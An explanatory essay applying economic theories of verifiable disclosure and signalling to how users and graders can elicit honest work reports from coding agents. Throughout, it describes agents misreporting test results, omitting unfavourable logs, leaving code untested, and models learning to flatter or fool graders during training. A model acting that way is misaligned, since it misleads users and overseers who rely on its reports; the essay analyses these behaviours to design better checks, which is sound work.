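# Verifiable disclosure and unfakeable signals as routes to honest language model outputs

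## What separates a mere claim from evidence

Verifiable disclosure and unfakeable signals can keep communication honest when the speaker would gain by misleading the listener. The first idea comes from economics, where theorists in the early 1980s studied speakers who can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. The second comes from biology, where some animal displays depend so directly on size or condition that a weaker animal cannot produce them. Both matter for language models because people now act on what a model tells them about its work, often without looking at the work.

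The theory treats communication as a game between a sender and a receiver. Economists use "type" to mean whatever the sender privately knows or is. In Sobel's (2019) *Lying and Deception in Games*, chance determines the type, and the sender observes it and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but never the type, and makes a decision that matters to both.

For example, a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user) has written a program and run ten tests on it, of which seven passed. The user was away and has to decide from the agent's report whether to use the program. The agent is the sender, the user is the receiver, and the type is the number of tests that passed, which is seven. We assume for now that the agent does better the more tests the user believes passed.

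Coding agents often misreport their own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and agents with the agents' own records. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support. Outright pretence looks rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of fourteen agent configurations in small repositories, each containing a shortcut that looked finished. In twelve runs, most configurations never passed off the shortcut as a finished job. The two results are compatible, since the 37% includes any overstatement, even a miscounted list. Twelve clean runs are also weak evidence that an agent never cheats, because one that cheats one time in ten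 would still get through twelve runs without cheating more than a quarter of the time.

### Four ways to report the same tests

The agent could write "nine of ten tests pass" even if only two did. This is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Its defining feature, according to Wolitzky (2024) in *Lecture 4*, is that the set of messages the sender can send does not depend on the truth.

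If the agent attaches a log that the test software wrote and the agent cannot alter, the messages available to it depend on the truth, and its report becomes a verifiable claim. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a definition from the economists Milgrom and Roberts, under which a verifiable message is a set of possibilities that includes the real one. If seven tests passed, the agent can prove "seven", show part of the log to prove "at least five", or disclose nothing. It cannot prove a false count such as "nine". How much the agent gains from being vague or silent depends on how the user interprets a missing log. Under some conditions, a suspicious interpretation leads nearly every sender to disclose, a process called unraveling.

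In a third version, the report is again a bare sentence, but the user reruns the tests on some jobs and fines the agent when the number is wrong. The agent can still write "nine", but a lying cost, here the expected fine, discourages it. If the user checks one job in five and the exaggeration is worth 2 points to the agent whether or not the user catches it, the fine has to exceed 10 points. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of one scale, with a lying cost of zero for cheap talk and a prohibitively high one for verifiable disclosure.

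In the last version, the agent makes no report. The user gives it a new bug of similar difficulty and watches it try to fix it without outside help. An agent that lacks the skill can't produce a fix, however much it would gain from doing so. Biologists call this an index signal, which is honest because the performance depends on the quality it signals. However, the demonstration reveals how capable the agent is, which is only indirect evidence of how many tests yesterday's program passed.

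One message can mix these forms. *Verification Required* (2026) presents MixTalk, a game in which language models play both sender and receiver. The receiver has tools that can check only some of the sender's information. Checking uses some of the receiver's resources, and the sender faces a penalty if the receiver detects a blatant lie about the checkable facts. This setup is closer to an ordinary work report than any of the pure cases are.

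### How much a bare statement can carry

Cheap talk can still carry information, depending on how far the two parties' interests agree. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the assumption that talk generally produces efficient outcomes and the assumption that nobody should ever believe it. If the agent gained only when the user had the right number, the user could believe a bare "seven", because the agent would gain nothing by lying. If the agent wants the user to accept the program whatever the true count, it will say whatever secures acceptance, so its statement carries no information.

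*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly align. In equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

The ten tests show why. Wolitzky illustrates the theory with squared losses. The user chooses an estimate $a$ and loses $(t-a)^2$, where $t$ is the true count, while the agent loses $(t+b-a)^2$, so the agent wants the estimate to be $b$ tests too high. In this example, every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and $b=1$.

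Exact reporting fails because, if the user took numbers at face value, an agent with seven passes would write "eight" and get the estimate it prefers. Coarse reporting can still work because moving up a band overshoots the estimate the agent wants. Suppose the agent chooses between "none", "one to three" and "four or more", and the user takes the average of the reported band as the estimate: 0, 2 or 7. An agent with three passes would like an estimate of 4, which is nearer to 2 than to 7, so it has no reason to exaggerate. An agent with four passes would like an estimate of 5, which is nearer to 7, so it truthfully reports the top band.

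At $b=1$, there can be at most three bands. At $b=2$, there can be at most two, such as "none or one" and "two or more", and at $b=3$ the user learns nothing.

When an agent's interests diverge from the user's, the user loses precision first, even if the agent never lies. An agent with seven passes who reports "four or more" has told the truth, and Sobel notes that the equilibria of the 1982 model can also be described as honest but incomplete.

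### Soundness and completeness

The value of evidence depends on how the receiver checks it. A check is sound if no false claim can pass it, and complete if every true claim can. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a receiver can reject every claim to get soundness or accept every claim to get completeness.

Evidence also has to be judged against a particular claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The line was genuine evidence that a check had run, but not that the check had found no problems, and a later validation found a formatting error. Similarly, an unalterable log may be excellent evidence that seven tests passed but poor evidence that the program works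 as intended.

Practical checks miss some unfaithful claims and flag some faithful ones. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. On 2,356 claims that human annotators had already judged, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones and missed about 13%, a failure of soundness. It also flagged about 2% of the faithful ones, a failure of completeness. One flagged claim was that an install command had generated a particular file. The annotators accepted it because the file was absent beforehand and the command had succeeded, but no later step confirmed that the file existed. When the same model received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them.

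A developer reading finished reports might accept a 13% miss rate. The same rate would be more troubling if the check were used as a score in training, because training can make the kinds of claim it misses more common.

### Where a language model gets its incentive

The argument refers to what an agent would "like", but it applies even if a language model does not like or intend anything. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent.

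Suppose the grader awards one point for each test that the report lists as passing, and never opens the log. A model whose programs pass seven tests will sometimes write "nine", through error or chance. Those reports score higher, so training makes them more frequent. If the grader instead opens the log and gives zero for any mismatch, training makes "seven" more frequent. The grading rule plays the same role as the payoff in the economists' game, regardless of what happens inside the model.

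In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adapt a definition of deception from research on animal behaviour. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, when X is not the case. Withholding a signal can also count. For a model, they suggest defining "benefit" as lower loss or higher reward, which a developer can measure. An untrue report is then deception if it earns the model reward and an error if it earns nothing. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a similar definition because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these systems. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by its effects, but allows intention-based analysis where a model's reasoning traces suggest strategic manipulation.

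There is some evidence that graders' reading habits shape outputs this way. Yang and colleagues cite a model that predicted what software tools would print. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from a judging model rose with no gain in accuracy. In another test they cite, however, constant persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so the incentive to flatter a grader exists only where the grader can be fooled.

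The analogy with game theory is imperfect. The sender in a game-theoretic model finds its best message immediately, whereas training can reinforce only what the language model happens to produce, so the model does not learn lies it never tries, even if they would be rewarded. Wolitzky points out that the receiver in cheap-talk models cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages. A developer who writes the grading rule before training starts has made that commitment, which gives the grader more leverage than an ordinary listener has.

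A user who reads the reports afterwards has much less influence over the model than the grader does. She can protect herself by treating a missing log as bad news, but this doesn't change the model's parameters unless the developer uses her reactions in later training. She may also interpret a report differently from the grader. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The agent could fit this training equally well by labelling code according to whether it is correct or by labelling it as the engineer would. The two policies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to see. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the second policy an evaluation simulator. In the ten-test case, an evaluation simulator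 would report whatever number the grader's check would accept, which is "seven" as long as the grader opens the log.

### Honest, true and not misleading

People use "honest" for several properties of a report, and a report can have one without the others. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the speaker considers most probable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the same division, measuring honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

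Whether language models have beliefs is contested, and developers have no simple way to observe them. For a coding agent, developers can instead consider what it had grounds to believe, given the logs, files and command outputs available to it. An honest report matches those grounds, even if it turns out to be false. If three of ten tests fail but faulty test software prints "ten passed", an agent that sees no sign of the fault and reports ten passes is being honest. An agent that reports seven passes without running anything is being dishonest, even though the number is correct.

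A report can be honest and true and still mislead. Sobel counts a message as deceptive when the sender expects it to leave the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. Suppose four of the ten tests cover the program's input handling, and all four are among the seven that passed. "Every input test passes" is true and well grounded, but a user who hears nothing else may assume that the other six pass too. A false report can also leave the user with a true belief. In Kartik's model, senders routinely exaggerate, and receivers know this and discount what they hear. If every agent adds two and every user subtracts two, an agent with seven passes falsely reports nine, and the user correctly believes seven.

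A grader that compares an agent's stated number with the log rewards honesty, in the sense that the statement matches the agent's grounds for making it. Rerunning the tests on a separate machine with sound software checks whether the number is true. Neither procedure checks what the user ends up believing.

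## Why a sender with evidence is driven to disclose it

A coding agent that can attach an unalterable log to its report can also leave the log out. If only two tests passed, the agent may prefer to omit it, because the user might assume an average result. This can fail because agents with good results attach their logs, so the user can take a missing log as a sign of a bad result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this argument for a seller who knows the quality of a product, generalising a result on takeover bids that he and Oliver Hart had published the year before. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made it for a salesman who chooses which data to show a buyer. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, cite Viscusi (1978) as an earlier source.

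Grossman's example is a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The label can be vague or missing, but it can't be false. If it reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty.

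### The ten tests, worked through

Suppose that at least one of the agent's ten tests always passes, and that its type, the number of tests that pass, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The agent wants the user's estimate of its type to be as high as possible. The user wants an accurate estimate, so when several types might have sent the same report, she uses their average. For now, the agent can either attach the whole log or say nothing.

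If every agent stayed silent, the user would estimate 5.5 passes for each. An agent with seven passes could raise that to 7 by attaching its log, and every agent with six or more would gain in the same way. Once those agents disclose, only agents with one to five passes omit their logs, so the user's estimate for a silent agent falls to 3. Agents with four or five passes then have a reason to disclose too, and the process continues.

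| Agents still silent | Estimate when the log is missing | Agents that gain by attaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end of this process, which is called unraveling, silence implies a single pass, and an agent with one pass gets an estimate of 1 whether or not it attaches the log. Unraveling doesn't benefit every agent that discloses. An agent with four passes would have preferred that every agent stay silent, which gave it an estimate of 5.5, and it discloses only because the better agents have already done so.

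The rows of the table are steps in the user's reasoning and don't have to happen as actual events. Grossman stresses that the buyers in his model need no experience of the seller, since they can work out from the seller's incentives alone who would stay silent. In training, however, the steps could happen one after another. If a grader scored each missing log by the average result of the agents that had recently omitted theirs, the score for omitting a log would fall as training made disclosure more common among the better performers. A developer could skip the intermediate steps by scoring every missing log as one pass from the start.

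### The equilibrium

Both papers also allow partial disclosure. In the ten-test case, let $T=\{1,\dots,10\}$. An agent of type $t$ can send any set $m\subseteq T$ that contains $t$. The set $\{7\}$ is an exact count, $\{5,\dots,10\}$ means "at least five", and $T$ is equivalent to silence because it rules nothing out.

The user's estimate after message $m$ is $a(m)$. In equilibrium, each type sends whichever message available to it has the highest $a(m)$. If some types send $m$, $a(m)$ is the average of those types. If no type sends $m$, the user still needs a belief about who would have sent it, and that belief can include only types in $m$.

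The sceptical reading sets

$$a(m)=\min m,$$

so the user treats every message as coming from the worst type that could have sent it. Every message available to an agent of type $t$ contains $t$, so its minimum can't exceed $t$. The agent can get an estimate of exactly $t$ by sending $\{t\}$, or by sending "at least $t$". If an agent with seven passes writes "at least five", it gets 5 and has hurt itself. Each type therefore sends a message whose lowest member is its own count, and the user's sceptical estimate turns out to be correct.

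The user must also be sceptical of silence when no agent is silent. Suppose every agent attaches its log, including the agent with one pass. The user then has no silent agents to average over. *Robust Pricing for Quality Disclosure* (2024) points out that full disclosure can last only if the receiver is certain that a silent sender would be the lowest type. If the user thought there was even a 10% chance that a silent agent had two passes, the user's estimate for a silent agent would be 1.1 passes, and the agent with one pass would stop disclosing.

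*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) calls a receiver "maximally skeptical" if she attributes a message to the lowest type able to send it. In the paper's model, if the sender can prove news better than the receiver's prior expectation, the receiver is maximally skeptical of every message the sender uses in every equilibrium.

### Why no pool of types can last

The argument so far shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium. Grossman and Milgrom also show that it is the only possible outcome in their models. Suppose agents with four and seven passes both report "at least four", and no one else does. The user's estimate is 5.5. The agent with seven passes can raise the estimate to 7 by sending $\{7\}$ instead, which no other type can send. The same happens whenever different types share a message, because the group's average is below its highest member.

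Milgrom's proof does this for all types at once. Let $m(t)$ be the message that type $t$ sends in equilibrium. Since every type can prove its own count, none accepts an estimate below it:

$$a(m(t))\ge t \quad\text{for every } t.$$

But the user's estimates are averages of the true types, so they are right on average:

$$E[a(m(t))]=E[t].$$

Both statements can hold only if $a(m(t))=t$ for every type $t$. The user can overrate one agent only by underrating another, and the underrated agent would gain by showing its log.

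The proof requires the buyer to respond to evidence when she gets it. Milgrom describes a second equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker kind, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. Milgrom dismisses this as unnatural because a buyer who received precise data would want to use it. He therefore requires a "sequential equilibrium", in which the buyer acts in her own interest after every possible report. That requirement is reasonable for a buyer, but a grading program may not meet it. A grader that never opens logs will ignore them even when a log would improve its scoring, so training a model on its scores gives the model no incentive to disclose evidence.

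Scepticism can also work when the receiver has limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the salesman has $N$ pieces of data and the buyer can take in only $k$ of them. The data are independent, and higher values always indicate a better product. Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the $k$ most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes the missing ones are no better than the worst she has seen. A user with time to read three of an agent's ten benchmark scores would see the best three and assume the other seven were no higher than the lowest of those. She learns less than she would from the full record, but the selection doesn't mislead her if she knows there were ten scores.

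### What the argument assumes

In the ten-test case, the argument needs six conditions:

- The user knows that the agent has evidence. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, which amounts to being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the log might not exist, silence has an innocent explanation.
- Disclosure is free. Grossman warns that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, although *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible if the cost never exceeds the value of the information disclosed.
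- False evidence is impossible. Grossman defends this by supposing that checking costs nothing after the sale, so that honest sellers guarantee their statements and buyers treat an unguaranteed statement as silence.
- Every type can prove what it is. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) attributes the 1981 results to the sender's ability to prove any true claim.
- The agent always wants a higher estimate, whatever its type.
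- The user draws the right inference from silence, and the agent expects her to. A trusting user who keeps estimating 5.5 gives weak agents no reason to disclose.

The condition about proof excludes claims that are too vague to check. Grossman's doctor can prove where he trained, but he can't prove that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A coding agent can't prove that "the code is clean" for the same reason.

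Harbaugh and To analyse a different problem, which arises when evidence is coarse. In their example, a sender's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a certificate can prove only that it is at least 0.4. The receiver also has a faint impression of her own, which is more likely to be favourable when quality is high. If nobody shows a certificate, a sender of quality 0.4 can expect an estimate of about 0.47, and a sender of quality 0.9 about 0.63. If the receiver assumes that anyone who shows a certificate has only just qualified, showing one leads to an estimate of 0.4, so every sender who has a certificate hides it.

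Here the receiver is sceptical of a sender who discloses, with some reason. The weakest qualifying senders lose least by giving up her private impression, so they are the most likely to disclose. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, and it becomes the only one if the certificate requires a quality above 0.5 or if there are enough grades. An agent with nine passes might therefore omit a badge that means "at least four passed" but still have good reason to attach a log with the exact count.

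Harbaugh and To offer some evidence from voicemail greetings in economics departments. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 faculty used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor", compared with 33 of 121 at universities without them. This fits their model, but a title may also be redundant at a prestigious department.

The ten-test argument also assumes that the user can adjust her action continuously, so that any improvement in her belief leads to a better response for the agent. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) emphasises this condition in the classical result. Many users, however, only accept or reject. Suppose the user accepts a program when she expects at least five passes, and the agent cares only about acceptance. If every agent stays silent, her estimate is 5.5 and she accepts. The agent with ten passes gains nothing by disclosing its log, and agents with one to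 four passes get programs accepted that she would have rejected had she known the count.

With a threshold of six, silence would lead to rejection, so agents with six or more passes would attach their logs and the user would make the right decision every time. A developer can get the same result at a threshold of five by setting a rule in advance to reject any report without a log. Agents with five or more passes would then disclose their logs, and the rest would be rejected.

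### The worst-case type

The sceptical reading works in the ten-test case because no agent wants to be mistaken for one with fewer passes. Later work looked for a condition that would also cover games in which senders can't be ranked from lower to higher. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, gave sufficient conditions for players to reveal all their private information through certifiable statements before a game. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, studied equilibria in which players reveal everything and the other players attribute any unexpected message to a single type of its sender.

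For that attribution to deter concealment, each message needs a worst-case type, a condition that Seidmann and Winter had used in 1997. Let $a^*(t)$ be the receiver's response when she knows that the type is $t$, and let $u(a,t)$ be the payoff to a sender of type $t$ from response $a$. A type $w$ in $m$ is a worst-case type for $m$ if

$$u(a^*(t),t)\ge u(a^*(w),t)\quad\text{for every } t\in m.$$

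This means no sender who could send $m$ would rather be taken for $w$ than be known for what it is. If the receiver treats every vague message as if it came from $w$, no sender gains by being vague. Hagenbach and colleagues give the example of a political decision maker who consults experts. When an expert leaves out data on some aspect of a problem, the decision maker assumes whatever would lead to a decision the expert would dislike.

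In the ten-test case, the worst-case type is the lowest count consistent with the message. In other settings, it can be the highest value. A buyer bargaining over a price does worst if the seller thinks she values the product highly, so a sceptical seller assumes that a vague buyer has the highest value consistent with her message.

Some games have no worst-case type. Suppose a strong agent wants the user to think it is weak, so that it gets easy work, while a weak agent wants the user to think it is strong. If the user interprets silence as weakness, the strong agent stays silent, and if she interprets it as strength, the weak agent does. No interpretation of silence leads both to disclose, so full disclosure is not an equilibrium.

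Full disclosure is possible when every message has a worst-case type, but other equilibria may also exist. To rule them out, Grossman and Milgrom also needed the fact that every pool of types contains at least one that would rather reveal itself.

### When hiding is also an equilibrium

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) examines games in which the sender never strictly gains by revealing her type completely, unlike in the classical case. The paper keeps the classical form of evidence, and assumes that every message has a worst-case type and that small changes in the receiver's beliefs don't disrupt her responses too much.

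Their main example is a buyer who can prove facts about what a product is worth to her before a monopolist sets a price. Suppose her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. If she discloses nothing, the seller's best price is 50 dollars. A buyer who values the product at 80 dollars then gains 30 dollars. If she proves that her value is 80, the seller charges 80 and she gains nothing.

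Full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If the seller assumes that a silent buyer's value is 100 and charges her that price, she does no better than a buyer who reveals everything. But complete silence is also an equilibrium. The seller charges silent buyers 50, and if a buyer offers evidence, the seller assumes the highest value consistent with it. That price is never below her true value, so she never gains by offering evidence.

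Partial disclosure can also be stable. Suppose buyers with values below 50 prove only that their values are below 50, while the others prove only that theirs are at least 50. The seller's best prices are 25 for the low group and 50 for the high group. No buyer can gain by showing different evidence, because the seller again responds to unexpected evidence by assuming the highest value consistent with it. Compared with complete silence, the buyer's average gain rises from 12.50 to about 15.60 dollars, and the seller's average revenue rises from 25 to about 31.25. Under full disclosure, the buyer gains nothing and the seller earns 50 on average.

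Ali and colleagues prove a theorem much broader than this example. They compare voluntary disclosure with information design, in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. Under their assumptions, any pair of average payoffs that information design can produce can be matched arbitrarily closely in some equilibrium of the disclosure game. The possibilities range from full revelation to complete concealment. The result requires many possible types, each with a small probability. With only two possible values for the buyer, in some cases she gets nothing in every equilibrium, although information design could give her something.

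This doesn't contradict the 1981 theorem. Ali and colleagues check a stylised version of the classical game, in which the sender always wants a higher estimate, and find that it violates their assumption that revealing everything never benefits the sender. The best type does better when the receiver knows its type than when she knows nothing, so it discloses, and unraveling follows. In the pricing game, the buyers with the most and the least to hide both get zero when the seller knows their values, so neither has a reason to disclose first. The games differ in how the receiver uses the information, since a market pays more for apples it knows are better, while a monopolist who learns a buyer's value takes her gain.

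Grossman concluded that the state has no need to compel disclosure when it costs nothing, but urged "extreme caution" about extending this to costly disclosure. Insurance raises the opposite worry, that customers who are free to show a genetic test might in practice have to. In 2008, the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Ali and colleagues find that allowing disclosure in such a market could bring customers close to the best outcome that information design offers, or leave them worse off than if they could disclose nothing, depending on which equilibrium arises.

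A coding agent whose user rewards higher test counts is like Grossman's seller, so a missing log should count against it. A language model that negotiates a purchase for its user is like Ali and colleagues' buyer. If it doesn't disclose the most its user would pay, the other party may learn nothing about that figure from its silence.

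## When silence stops revealing the truth

A missing test log signals a bad result only if the user knows that the agent has a log. If some agents have no log, an agent with a poor result can withhold its own and pass for one of them. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the managers have no news or bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988) develop this answer in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

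### How many agents can hide

Suppose a program's quality $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with probability $p$ the agent has a log that proves $x$. An agent with a log can attach it or say nothing, and an agent without one can't prove that it has none. As before, the agent wants a high estimate and the user wants an accurate one.

An agent attaches its log if $x$ is higher than the estimate it would get by staying silent. The lowest quality that agents disclose, $T$, must therefore equal the user's estimate after silence:

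$$T=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pT\cdot\frac{T}{2}}{(1-p)+pT}.$$

The silent agents are a mixture. A share $1-p$ of all agents have no log, and their average quality is one half. A further share $pT$ have logs showing less than $T$, and their average is $T/2$. Multiplying out gives $pT^2+2(1-p)T-(1-p)=0$, and the positive solution is

$$T=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Agents that have a log | Threshold, and estimate after silence | Agents that stay silent | Silent agents that are hiding a log |
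|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even slight doubt about whether an agent has a log allows a lot of concealment. In the bottom row, only one agent in a hundred has no log, but nine others can withhold theirs and pass as having none. In the ten-test example, agents with one to four passes stay silent if half of all agents have logs, and those with one or two passes stay silent if 90% do.

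This hurts the agents that really have no log. At $p=0.9$, their programs have an average quality of 0.5, but the user estimates it at 0.24. The programs of agents hiding logs average 0.12 and receive the same estimate. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that the model has only one equilibrium for any continuous distribution of quality, and that the threshold is always below the average.

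### What a record of the test run changes

A user who reads "I fixed the bug" with no mention of tests may not know whether the agent ran any. Suppose the testing software adds a line to a record whenever a run finishes. The line doesn't give the result, and the agent can't delete it. If the user finds the line but the agent hasn't shown her a log, she knows that it is withholding a result, and unraveling starts again. If there is no line, she can estimate 0.5, and she no longer lowers her estimate for an agent that has no log because other agents hide theirs.

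The user doesn't have to look for the line every time. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has received information. In the example with $p=0.5$, a user who looks for the line on a random half of all jobs lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.28.

The line has to show that the run produced a usable result, because a run that began may still have crashed. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, study receivers who know neither the facts nor whether the sender knows them. A 2016 version of the paper gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. Even if the buyer knows that the seller ran the test, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

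The agent's claim that "the test environment was unavailable" can't replace the record, because it is cheap talk. The 2016 model lets the sender state whether it has information, but the receiver learns nothing from the statement. The paper opens with the example of Alberto Gonzales, the US Attorney General, who told senators 64 times in a four-hour hearing in 2007 that he could not recall the answer. The senators couldn't tell from these replies what he knew.

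A record of finished runs also gives the agent a reason not to run the tests. If the user treats a missing entry as innocent, an agent whose program will probably fail does better by leaving it untested. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed the same problem with sellers, who may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. If the agent could have run the tests, the user should therefore be suspicious of an untested program as well as of a missing log.

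### Which results an agent hides

So far the agent has wanted the highest possible estimate, so it has hidden its worst results. Hummel and colleagues find that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows, but that what the sender hides depends on how closely its interests match the receiver's. A manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are close to the investors' discloses the extremely bad news and withholds the moderately bad.

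Suppose half of all agents have logs, and each agent wants the user's estimate of its quality to be 0.1 too high. An agent that attaches its log always gets an estimate 0.1 lower than it wants. In equilibrium, the user's estimate for a silent agent is 0.48. An agent with a quality of 0.4 wants an estimate of 0.5, so it stays silent because 0.48 is closer to that than 0.4. An agent with a quality of 0.1 wants an estimate of 0.2, so it attaches its log because 0.48 is much too high. Agents with logs hide results between 0.28 and 0.48 and disclose all others.

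An agent that reports its serious failures may still leave out its mediocre results, so an admission of failure is less reassuring than it looks. A developer who checks only whether the agent reports serious failures won't find these omissions.

Hummel and colleagues also identify a case in which full disclosure fails even though the receiver knows that the sender has the facts. It fails when there is no worst case for the receiver to assume after silence. For example, an agent may be reporting how many seconds a program takes to finish, and that number may have no upper limit. Whatever time the user assumes after silence, an agent with a slower program gains by saying nothing. A time limit on the run would give the user a worst case to assume.

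### Expecting more evidence

In the table, the estimate after silence falls as logs become more common. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version of this pattern for senders who may have many kinds of evidence and can show any part of it that the rules allow. One sender type ranks above another if it could imitate the other by withholding evidence. A receiver expects more evidence under one set of beliefs than under another if, for every such pair, she thinks the higher-ranked type relatively more likely. She then responds less favourably to every message, whatever her preferences. Conversely, if one set of beliefs makes receivers more sceptical than another whatever their preferences, they must expect more evidence under it. Both results concern the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

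Rappoport gives the example of a prosecutor choosing jurors. A juror who knows a lot about forensic science expects DNA results and treats their absence as a weakness in the case. Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) found that such jurors were less likely to convict on the same evidence.

Users should treat a coding agent's report the same way. Suppose it includes the results of the unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, but doesn't say whether the whole program runs. A user who knows that the agent had the tools to run the program should think less of the report than a user who believes the agent could only edit files. The agent therefore benefits if users underestimate what it can check.

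### When disclosure has a price

Verrecchia (1983) kept the assumption that everyone knows the sender has evidence, and added a cost of disclosing it. If the cost is $c$, an agent attaches its log when $x-c$ is higher than the estimate after silence. Smith gives the condition for the threshold as $T-c=E[x\mid x\le T]$. With quality uniform from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is $T/2$, so

$$T=2c.$$

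If disclosure costs 0.1, agents with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and their quality is estimated at 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Silence is still informative here. At $c=0.1$ the user knows that a silent agent's quality is below 0.2, so her estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1. Silence is less informative when evidence can be missing, because a silent agent might have written a perfect program and have no way to prove it.

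The disclosing agents gain nothing on average by disclosing. The user's estimates average 0.5 with or without disclosure, but 80% of agents give up 0.1 each to disclose. Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing.

A grading rule could discourage a language model from attaching evidence by marking down long reports. If attaching a log lowers a report's score by 0.1, on a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1, training will favour leaving out logs that show quality below 0.2. A developer who wants short reports can avoid this by excluding attachments from the length count.

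Smith applies the cost model where managers clearly have the information, as when firms redact terms from contracts they have to file with the regulator. He thinks the missing-evidence model fits drug development better, since investors don't know when trial results will arrive. Neither model explains why managers so often volunteer bad news about earnings. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits, but both models assume that managers care only about the current share price.

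### Readers who trust silence

Disclosure can also fail even when the sender certainly has evidence and can freely show it, if the receiver isn't suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired the players at random and showed one of them, the sender, a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number or skip. Lying was impossible, and the receiver knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to skip. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

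In theory, senders will report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers will guess 1 when they see a blank. Senders actually reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time. Among players who kept one role throughout and got no feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after a blank, when the true average was 1.73.

The senders had judged the receivers well. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed after a blank, the answers in the same group averaged 2.27, so hiding a 2 was a sensible choice. The receivers were less accurate about the senders. They thought senders with a 2 had reported it about 27% of the time, when the real figure was 42%, so they took too many blanks for 2s.

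Another 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, which matches the ten-test example. When the sender left the number blank, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, while the true average was 2.62. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 5.5, so these receivers understood that silence suggested a low number but underestimated how low. Senders with a 3 reported it 41% of the time, and senders with a 4 reported it 71% of the time, which is roughly where reporting became better for them than silence.

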